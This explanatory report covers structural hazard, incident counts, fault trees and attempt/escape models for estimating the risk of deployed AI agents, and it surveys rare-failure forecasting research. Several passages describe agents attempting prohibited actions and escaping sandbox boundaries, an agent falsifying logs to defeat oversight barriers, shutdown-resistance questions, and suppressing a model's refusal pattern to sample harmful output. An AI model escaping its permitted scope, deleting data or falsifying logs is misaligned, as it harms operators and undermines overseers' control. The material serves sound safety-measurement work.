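# Structural Hazard and Incident Counts in AI Deployment Risk

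## What hazard, exposure, incident and risk mean

People can judge how dangerous a deployed AI system is from the system itself or from the record of harm it has already caused. A structural estimate uses design analysis or tests to assess what the system has permission to do, how often it does something dangerous in tests, and what would prevent such an action from causing harm. This estimate can differ widely from what the record suggests, because the record also depends on how much the system is used. A fairly safe system that runs millions of times a day may have a long record of harm, while a dangerous one that few people use may have none.

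Safety engineers developed most of this vocabulary while working on weapons, aircraft and industrial plants. Writers on AI policy have since borrowed the words and redefined some of them, so "hazard" and "incident" now each have several meanings.

### Hazard

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unintended event that results in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The standard is still in use; a supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) refers to its risk levels. A condition can be a hazard before any mishap has happened, so a saw without a blade guard is a hazard on the day it leaves the factory. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, similarly defines a hazard as a "potential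 source of harm".

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst. In the handbook's example, a chemical plant's release of toxic gas is a hazard even if the wind carries the gas away from the town and nobody is hurt. The definition separates the release from the wind because engineers can control only the release. The handbook also excludes states that the system must be in to do its job, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash.

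Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, change the customer database to settle support requests. Having write access to the database is the agent's normal working state. An unauthorised deletion sent to the live database is a hazard in the handbook's sense, even if a backup or a timeout happens to save the data.

Both definitions describe a condition that is either present or absent, but an assessor needs a quantity to compare two systems. From here on, *structural hazard* means the chance, per unit of use, that a system as designed and deployed would cause a given harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Statisticians use the word "hazard" similarly. For example, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats hazards as rates at each successive attempt by an agent.

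Such a number can be put on software, although some safety engineers object. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, meaning that a fault in the code causes a failure whenever the conditions for it arise. A systematic fault still has a frequency in use, because those conditions arise in some tasks and not in others. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design faults responsible. Khlaaf is right that the cause lies in the design, but her own illustration places biased output from a language model in a likelihood band between one in a thousand and one in ten. Her objection does count against applying a rate from one setting to another where the conditions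 that trigger the fault are more common.

### Incident, near miss and the OECD's "AI hazard"

An *incident* is an event in which the harm, or the unauthorised effect under study, occurred, whether or not anyone intended it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) avoids the word "accident" because its analysis also has to cover deliberate misuse. An incident becomes a *recorded incident* when somebody notices it, reports it and enters it in a dataset.

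A *barrier* is anything that can stop a dangerous action from causing harm, such as a permission check, network isolation or a human reviewer. A *near miss* is an event that got past some of the barriers before another one, or luck, stopped it. For example, suppose the database agent issues a command to delete every customer record in a region. The permission check lets it through and a tired employee approves it, but the connection has timed out, so the command fails and no data is lost.

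Others would classify the timed-out deletion as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

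The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system leads to harm. It defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", including near misses. These definitions come from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept them. Perset and Aranda add that elements of a system's design, training and operating context can also be hazards, which is closer to the engineering meaning of the term.

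In practice, though, the OECD counts press reports, which its monitor sorts into incidents, hazards and unrelated items (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, is labelled a hazard because a company published research on the dangers of AI agents. According to the entry, the article reports no actual harm. A rise in OECD hazards may therefore mean that more people are issuing warnings. It does not measure how dangerous any particular design is. The rest of this report uses "hazard" in the OECD's sense only when it names the OECD.

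### Severity and risk

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. MIL-STD-882E divides it into four categories. Catastrophic covers a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and Critical covers a permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million or more. The lower two are Marginal and Negligible, and Negligible covers losses under $100,000. *Risk* combines severity with probability. The standard uses a grid to combine them, and an improbable catastrophe and a frequent mishap of negligible severity are both rated "Medium".

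The standard also has a probability level called Eliminated, for a hazard that is no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot reduce a hazard to this level. For the database agent, eliminating the hazard would mean removing its permission to delete. An approval step makes a wrongful deletion less likely but does not eliminate the hazard.

### The equation

Four quantities determine how many incidents an assessor should expect to find on record:

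expected recorded incidents = exposure × rate of dangerous actions × chance that the barriers fail × reporting probability

In symbols, *R* = *N* × *d* × *b* × *r*, where *d* × *b* is the structural hazard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes nearly the same division, listing three factors that raw incident counts mix together: the propensity to observe and report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. The equation splits the last factor into *d* and *b* because the model and the barriers around it can change separately.

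*Exposure* (*N*) is the amount of use in which an incident could occur. For the database agent, it might be the number of support requests handled or the number of commands sent to the database. If the agent sends forty commands per request, its hazard per request is much larger than its hazard per command. For self-driving cars, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that counts of crashes, or of times the automation hands over or a human takes the wheel, are not risk estimates without a stated exposure. MIL-STD-882E accounts for exposure by describing likelihood separately for one item and for a fleet. A mishap at its "Remote" level is unlikely in the life of one item but "can reasonably be expected to occur" across the whole fleet. Public incident databases mostly lack an exposure figure.

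The *rate of dangerous actions* (*d*) is how often, per task, the agent does something that would cause the harm if nothing stopped it. Here that means sending a deletion nobody asked for. The rate depends on the model, its instructions, and the requests customers send.

The *chance that the barriers fail* (*b*) is the conditional probability that every barrier lets a dangerous action through, given that one occurs. If the permission check misses 1 bad deletion in 20 and the reviewer misses 1 in 50, together they miss 1 in 1,000, but only if the reviewer also misses 1 in 50 of the deletions that the check misses. That rate could be higher, because both may miss a subtle deletion. Engineers use fault trees, among other tools, to calculate such combined probabilities.

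A barrier's strength, *b*, is how often it stops a dangerous action that reaches it, which is different from how often a barrier is present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to a blog summary, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), 80% of the tool calls had some safeguard, such as a permission or a human approval, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 80% figure covers only the presence of safeguards, so it does not give a value for *b*.

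The *reporting probability* (*r*) is the chance that an incident is recorded once it has occurred. Someone at the company has to notice the missing customers, trace the loss to the agent rather than to a colleague's mistake, and report it to whoever keeps the dataset. The value varies by dataset. A company's internal log may contain nearly every incident, while a public database built from news reports may contain almost none of this kind.

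If the logs contain only completed harm, an assessor cannot separate *d* from *b*, because a thousand dangerous actions with a strong barrier can produce the same number of completed harms as ten with a weak one. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* therefore recommends recording every attempt, whether blocked or completed. None of the evaluations and incident reports it examined contained enough information to estimate the hazards.

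The equation is limited because it assumes a chain in which the agent acts, the barriers fail and harm follows. Leveson and Thomas argue in the *STPA Handbook* that models built on chains of failures leave out unsafe interactions among parts that each work as specified. For example, two agents could each make a permitted change to the same customer's account and together corrupt it. An assessor can widen the definition of "dangerous action" to include the pair of changes, but has to think of the possibility first. If nobody does, the interaction is missing from *d* and the structural estimate is too low.

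### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two companies run database agents behind equally good barriers, and every incident reaches the record.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Tasks with a dangerous action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Dangerous actions in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the barriers fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reporting probability | 1 | 1 |
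| Expected recorded incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Structural hazard per task | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected incidents at 1,000,000 tasks | 1 | 100 |

Suppose each system does have its one incident. Their incident counts are the same, but B is 100 times as hazardous per task, and at A's volume it would have an expected 100 incidents. Each system also has about 999 blocked actions, so only the counts per task show the difference. If A grew to 10 million tasks, it would have about ten incidents to B's one and would look more hazardous, even though its hazard per task would still be a hundredth of B's.

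Risk depends on the severity of the harm as well as the hazard, and severity may differ between the two systems. If an incident costs $10 million at A, which holds payment records, and $50,000 at B, the expected loss per task is $10 for A and $5 for B. A is then riskier per task, even though its chance of an incident is far smaller.

### What moves the count and what moves the hazard

The incident count rises in proportion to use, as A's growth shows. It can also change for reasons unrelated to use.

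A *trigger* is a circumstance that must be present for a hazard to cause an incident. For example, a database agent might delete the wrong records only when a customer asks it to merge two accounts. It will look safe in a quarter with few such requests, even though its structural hazard, averaged over the work it is meant to do, has not changed. A hazard figure therefore needs a statement of the conditions it applies to. Khlaaf proposes that AI developers adopt the "operational design domain" used in automated driving, which sets out the operating conditions a system is designed for.

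Reporting also affects incident counts. If B's company records only one incident in ten, the expected count over 10,000 tasks drops from 1 to 0.1, and about nine times in ten B, the more hazardous system, will have no recorded incidents. The people who maintain a dataset can also change it. In November 2024 the OECD replaced the machine-learning method that sorted news for its monitor with one based on large language models, and began relabelling the older entries.

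Chance accounts for the rest. If incidents are independent, a system with an expected count of 1 has a 37% chance of having no incidents, a 37% chance of having one and a 26% chance of having two or more. So B might well have had no incidents and A three, with both machines exactly as they are.

The hazard can also change while the incident count stays the same, as when an agent is given a new permission. If the company lets the agent issue refunds, wrongful refunds become possible that day. The absence of past wrongful refunds is not reassuring, because the agent could not have issued any.

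A new model can also raise the structural hazard without any visible change in what the agent is allowed to touch. Suppose system A handles 10,000 tasks a day, and at that volume its owner expects an incident about every 100 days. The owner then installs a model that takes a dangerous action in 1 task in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the barriers catch the new model's mistakes as well as they caught the old one's, the structural hazard rises tenfold and the expected wait for an incident falls to ten days. There is about an even chance that the first week passes without an incident.

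## Estimating the hazard from a system's design

To estimate a structural hazard from the design, an assessor works backwards from the harm. They name the loss, list the system states that could lead to it, trace the paths into those states, put a number and a range on every step, and multiply. The multiplication takes minutes, but finding the paths takes much longer, and any path that nobody finds adds nothing to the estimate.

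A third fictional company, C, has a database agent that handles 10 million support requests a year. A permission check screens every deletion the agent sends, and a human reviewer approves or rejects those that pass.

### Listing the dangerous states

STPA, the method taught in the *STPA Handbook*, covers the first three steps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI.

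Analysts first name the losses and the hazards. At C, the loss is the destruction of a customer's records, and one hazard is an unrequested deletion on its way to the live database. Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. C's manager writes the agent's instructions, and the agent sends commands, which the check and the reviewer can stop. The manager can see what happened from the logs.

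Next, the analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways it could be unsafe. It could be missing when the system needs it, given when the system does not need it, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. C's agent might fail to restore a record it removed by mistake, delete a record that nobody mentioned, merge two accounts before the backup has finished, or keep running a clean-up after it has dealt with the customer's problem. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

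The causes need not include a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems alongside human error. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, gives the example of a spacecraft that detected touchdown with sensors in its landing legs. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which the software requirements did not mention. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Something similar could happen at C if the reviewer sees only the agent's command and not the customer's request. The reviewer would then approve a well-formed deletion of the wrong record, even though everyone had followed the procedure.

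STPA identifies what to prevent but does not assign probabilities, so an assessor cannot use it alone to estimate how often hazards will occur. It may also miss some hazards, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that guarantees finding them all. The work is slow, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies STPA's cost, rather than its value, as the limit on its use. That paper uses a language model for some of the analysis, then applies STPA to the resulting tool. The new hazards include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved validation errors.

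### Putting numbers on the paths

A fault tree starts from the loss and works back to the combinations of events that would cause it. An event tree starts from one event and works forward, branching at each barrier, which may hold or fail. When several events must all happen, the assessor multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. When any one of several paths could cause the loss, the assessor adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

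For C, the loss at the top of the fault tree is the deletion of a wrong record. It requires three events:

- The agent sends a deletion outside the scope of the request: 1 in 2,000 requests.
- The permission check fails to stop it: 1 in 50.
- The reviewer approves it: 1 in 5.

1/2,000 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/500,000

The same figures are easier to check as counts in an event tree. The agent sends 5,000 out-of-scope deletions a year. The check stops 4,900 of them, the reviewer stops 80 of the remaining 100, and 20 reach the database.

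The first figure would come from tests of the agent, which the next section covers. The reviewer's figure has to apply to deletions that have already passed the check.

Each figure also needs a range. Suppose the assessor thinks each of the three could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the annual count could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 540. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case, if each range is treated as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7, and the count runs from about 3 to 130. The wider range is safer if all three figures come from the same unrepresentative set of test requests.

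Multiplying the hazard by the severity of the harm gives an expected loss. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write this loss as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. Their derivation assumes that harm never occurs without a failure, which is not true of the spacecraft unless "failure" includes a gap in the requirements. The derivation also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often failures occur. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this could be wrong, for example if companies test their most automated systems harder.

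Srivastava and Sah's illustration shows why the source of the inputs matters. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah treat that loss as the expected loss, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure becomes harm, and infer that each deployment had a 98% chance of failing. A single loss cannot support that inference, because a firm whose deployments failed 1 time in 100 could have lost the same amount when one failed.

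### When one fault disables two barriers

C's figure of 1 in 500,000 depends on the reviewer catching as many of the incorrect deletions that pass the check as the assessor's tests suggest. But suppose the check and the reviewer's screen use the same table of which records belong to which customer. When the table is wrong, the check passes the deletion and the screen shows it to the reviewer as correct. This is a common cause, a single fault that disables several barriers at once.

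If every failure of the check comes from the table, the reviewer approves all 100 deletions that get past it. The hazard is then 1/2,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 100,000, and C has 100 incidents a year instead of 20. Tests that give the reviewer ordinary bad deletions and a correct table would still find a miss rate of 1 in 5.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between those two. If *β* is the share of the check's failures that also blind the reviewer, then

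hazard = 1/2,000 × 1/50 × [*β* + (1 − *β*) × 1/5]

If *β* is a quarter, the annual count doubles to 40. If *β* is a half, the count is 60, and 50 of those come from the table. Hiring a second reviewer who also misses 1 in 5 and uses the same screen would only reduce the 60 to 52. Giving the first reviewer an independent source of information would reduce it further.

An AI agent can itself be the common cause. If C's agent writes the summary that the reviewer reads, one misunderstanding can produce both the wrong deletion and a convincing explanation for it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies Leveson's book of the same name to AI, argues that a capable agent can in principle act on any layer of the system meant to oversee it. An agent that falsified its logs, for example, would weaken every barrier that depends on them. An assessor should therefore list what each barrier relies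 on, and treat two barriers as independent only if their lists do not overlap.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines such trees into an estimate for a whole plant or spacecraft. It gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme and is now standard in nuclear power, where engineers can often estimate the total risk from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and switches. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach does not carry over directly to AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The network's behaviour can also change with a new release or further training, and it may fail in ways that are not in anyone's diagram.

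In this version, assessors first list the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that lead to harm, then split each scenario into steps. In a simplified example, the probability of harm is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers probabilities of 1 in 10 or higher, and the bottom band covers those below 1 in a trillion.

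Wide bands are reasonable when nobody has data, but they lose information that matters for a busy system. The bands refer to the chance of an outcome within a set period. Over a year, C is practically certain to have at least one incident whether its expected number is 20 or 100, so both would go in the top band. The method also reports the highest-rated scenario in each group instead of adding the scenarios up. Ten separate paths, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, but none of them is rated higher than 1 in 10,000. However, teams that still disagree after comparing their reasons record the highest well-supported estimate, which pushes the result up. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating a risk.

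The choice of method depends on the system and on what the assessor still needs to find out. STPA suits designs that can still change and systems whose danger lies in how their parts interact. A fault tree suits a single loss with a few testable barriers against it. An event tree suits an event that can end in several ways, such as a deletion that staff might reverse within the hour or not notice until the backups have expired. Wisakanto and colleagues' method suits a general-purpose model with too many uses to draw a detailed tree for each. C's assessor would do best to find the paths with STPA and then quantify them with a fault tree.

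### Attempt rate and boundary yield

So far each request has involved at most one dangerous action, but agents often retry, and a blocked agent may try something else. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, a preprint by Mohamed Aly Bouke, models a run as a series of attempts. The run ends if the agent completes the task within its permitted scope, stops safely, or has an effect outside that scope, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise the run continues, up to a maximum number of attempts.

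The chance of an escape at any one attempt is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the attempt rate, the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and *b* is the boundary yield, the chance that the environment lets it take effect. This is the earlier product *d* × *b*, counted per attempt instead of per task. Training and instructions mostly change *a*, while permissions and isolation mostly change *b*. The two are not fully separate, because an agent's next attempt may depend on what the environment has just blocked.

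Let *s* be the chance per attempt of finishing in scope, *g* the chance of stopping safely, and *h* the sum *s* + *g* + *e*. If these chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence. The bracketed term is the chance that the run has ended by attempt *K*, and *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are escapes.

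Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to escape as to finish, and that never stop safely. Each chance is 0.01 per attempt for the first agent and 0.10 for the second. After ten attempts, the first has escaped in about 9% of runs (0.091 by the formula, though the preprint prints 0.092) and the second in 44.6%. With unlimited attempts, both would reach 50%. An escape rate measured under one limit on attempts is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another. An operator willing to accept a 5% chance of escape could allow the first agent five attempts, but the second has a 10% chance of escaping on its first attempt.

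The formula also shows why safe stopping matters. If a task is impossible within scope, *s* is zero, and an agent that never stops will eventually escape as long as *e* is above zero. If the agent instead has a 0.09 chance of stopping and a 0.01 chance of escaping at each attempt, it escapes in at most 10% of runs, however many attempts it gets.

A few published studies count both attempts and effects. In one that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in an effect. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt and 3 had an effect, or about one in eight of the runs with an attempt. Counting only completed actions in the second study would give little idea of how often the agent tried. A study of 840 runs found no unauthorised tool calls, but Bouke interprets this as the test environment blocking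 the prohibited tools. If so, *b* was zero, and the result would have been the same for any value of *a*.

Common causes can also link separate runs. If ten runs of Bouke's first agent each make ten attempts and are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 62%. If the runs share a model and an environment, the chance could be anywhere from 9% to 91%, but the expected number of escapes is still about 0.9. If the runs are perfectly linked, the agent escapes in all ten runs in roughly one batch in eleven, and in none of the runs in the other batches. A fault shared between runs therefore makes incidents cluster without changing their average number, unlike a fault shared between barriers, which raises the average.

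### What published reports leave out

Bouke also audited 22 incident reports and 102 agent evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to check whether anyone could estimate these quantities from published work. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let an out-of-scope effect through. The other two were experiments designed to keep the effect inside a sandbox.

People mostly write incident reports after something has got through, so the attempts that failed are missing, and 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of *b*. The reports did not include the number of earlier attempts or how many of them the environment had blocked. Blocked attempts are useful evidence, and a later section discusses them.

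The 102 evaluations had different gaps, and as a result none could supply the full model. Eighty-seven recorded either an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a full, separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing. Only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those did so only partly. The evaluations counted attempts in 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, so their rates are not comparable.

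The audit has weaknesses. Bouke wrote both the model and the questions, and a second reader agreed with only 55% of the answers on whether the task in an incident had been possible within scope. Most of those disagreements were over whether a report gave enough detail to answer the question. The main finding is more reliable, because no evaluation would pass even if every unclear answer counted in its favour. For now, an assessor who wants *a* and *b* for a particular agent has to measure them, for example by fixing *b* in a test environment, counting the attempts there, and testing the real barriers separately.

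### Paths left out

Besides overlooking a common cause, which makes the multiplication wrong, an assessor can underestimate the hazard by omitting a path, which leaves a term out of the sum. Suppose that in 1 of every 20,000 requests, C's agent makes two changes that the permission check allows but that together corrupt an account, and that staff fail to notice and repair 1 in 10 of these. This path has a hazard of 1 in 200,000 and adds 50 incidents a year to the 20 in the fault tree, so the assessor would miss most of the harm even if every number in the original tree were exact.

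No formula can supply a path that is missing from the tree. A second team can give some idea of how much is missing by building its own list without seeing the first. Many new entries on the second list suggest that neither is close to complete. Widening the range around 1 in 500,000 is a poor substitute for this check, because the range describes only uncertainty about the steps already in the tree.

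### Treating capability as hazard

Estimates can also be too high, such as when an assessor finds that a model can do something dangerous and treats that ability as the hazard itself. In Wisakanto and colleagues' example, this means setting the chance of misuse and the chance of harm to 1.

Biology offers a rare experimental test of one of those later steps. Language models have outscored experts on tests of laboratory knowledge, which raised the concern that they would help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models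 of the time.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both sets of figures were at least five times too high for the AI group and implied a large benefit that did not appear. An assessor who had used either set for this step would have overstated the hazard considerably.

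The trial does not rule out that AI helped. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates (AI to no AI) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut completion by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis devised afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

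The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could raise or lower the success rate. Participants had an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and models with their safety filters switched off, which would make success more likely. But they had only eight weeks and a four-hour introduction to using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. For a model released since then, an assessor could reasonably put a completion rate of about 5% near the low end of the range for this step, with the high end well above it.

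## Measuring rare failures before release

Company C's fault tree started from a test result showing that the agent sends an out-of-scope deletion in 1 of every 2,000 requests. A test of 20,000 requests would show about ten of those deletions, which is enough to estimate a rough rate. If the agent also wiped a whole table once in every 500,000 requests, the same test would miss that failure 96% of the time, but C's 10 million requests a year would include about 20 table wipes.

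A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate the rate, an assessor can extrapolate from the riskiest test queries, sample from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, or replay real conversations with the new model. These methods mainly measure *d*, the rate of dangerous actions, so the barriers need separate tests.

A failure can be rare because few requests provoke it, or because the model seldom produces it in response to any request. The second kind is possible because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. C's agent might wipe the table almost every time a customer uses a certain phrase, which 1 customer in 500,000 does, or it might wipe the table once in 500,000 tries at any ordinary request. The failure rate is about the same in both cases, but an assessor would need to test more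 varied requests to find the phrase, and repeat requests more times to find the random failure.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, close part of that gap with the *elicitation probability*, *p*, which is the chance that a model's answer to one fixed query shows the behaviour being studied. A query that has produced only safe answers so far can still have a *p* of 1 in 5,000. The group, most of them at Anthropic, use the largest values of *p* in a small test to forecast the largest values in a much bigger set of queries. The method has four steps:

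1. Draw *m* test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and find each one's *p*, for example by sampling many answers and counting.
2. Turn each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). A *p* of 1 in a million scores −2.6, 1 in 100 scores −1.5, and 1 in 2 scores 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of test queries that score at least *ψ*.
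4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and turn the score found there back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest *p* is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000, and the line passes through both. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% then raises *p* from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which multiplies the exponent by three quarters. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold reduction in the share of queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters again. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a *p* of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

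The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. One, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect the Gumbel pattern for language models, but the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

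They forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest *p* among the *n* queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose *p* exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once. These can differ widely, as two invented sets of 100,000 queries show:

| | Every query fails 1 time in 10,000 | One query fails 9 times in 10, the rest never |
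|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 0.5) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 99.995% | 90% |
| Expected failures | 10 | 0.9 |

None of the three is the incident equation's *d*, the average of *p* over all queries. An assessor can get *d* by averaging the measured probabilities together with the forecast tail. Aggregate risk is a poor substitute for *d* because it is close to 100% whether the assessor should expect ten failures or ten thousand.

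For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast the risk from the worst query using small samples, then checked the forecasts against larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72% did.

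Across that range, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The baseline's estimates were also too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is.

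The average error was fiftyfold, even though 72% of forecasts were within tenfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by more than a thousandfold on average. So the method is usually close but occasionally very wrong, and the forecasts come without uncertainty ranges that could help identify the bad ones. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by a factor of about five.

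Behaviour frequency was easier to forecast, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. The bell-curve baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because moderately underestimating the highest probabilities meant vastly underestimating how many queries would cross a threshold.

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model but leaves out every other wording of the same information. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Its average error for worst-query risk was a factor of 1.5, which is encouraging, but the forecasts reached no further than 10,000 queries and the probabilities involved were much larger.

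A second experiment is closer to C's problem, because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues varied an assistant's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten, half the baseline's. However, a model's choice between two options may differ from what it does with a live database.

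The largest extrapolations covered about three powers of ten, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Attackers break that assumption when they change their queries in response to the model's refusals.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Finding *p* by counting takes many samples. A query with a *p* of 1 in 10,000 needs 10,000 samples to produce one harmful answer on average, and several times that for a steady estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, to reduce the number of samples needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from a version of the model that fails often, then correct for how much more often it fails.

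To make the less safe version of the model, the researchers compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and extract the pattern associated with refusing. They partly remove this pattern while the model runs, so it refuses less without retraining. A copy that behaves too differently from the original gives unstable estimates, so the researchers also blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the copy write only the opening words and the original write the rest. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the queries.

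They then sample *k* answers from the copy. A judge model marks each answer *x* as harmful (*h* = 1) or not (*h* = 0), and each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original was to write it:

estimate of *p* = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*_original(*x*) / *P*_copy(*x*)

Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original was on average 1/4,000 as likely to write each of those 200. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate by counting harmful answers from the original itself would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

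Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers but reached only 63.9% after 10,000, so a test with one answer per request would have rated the two models the same.

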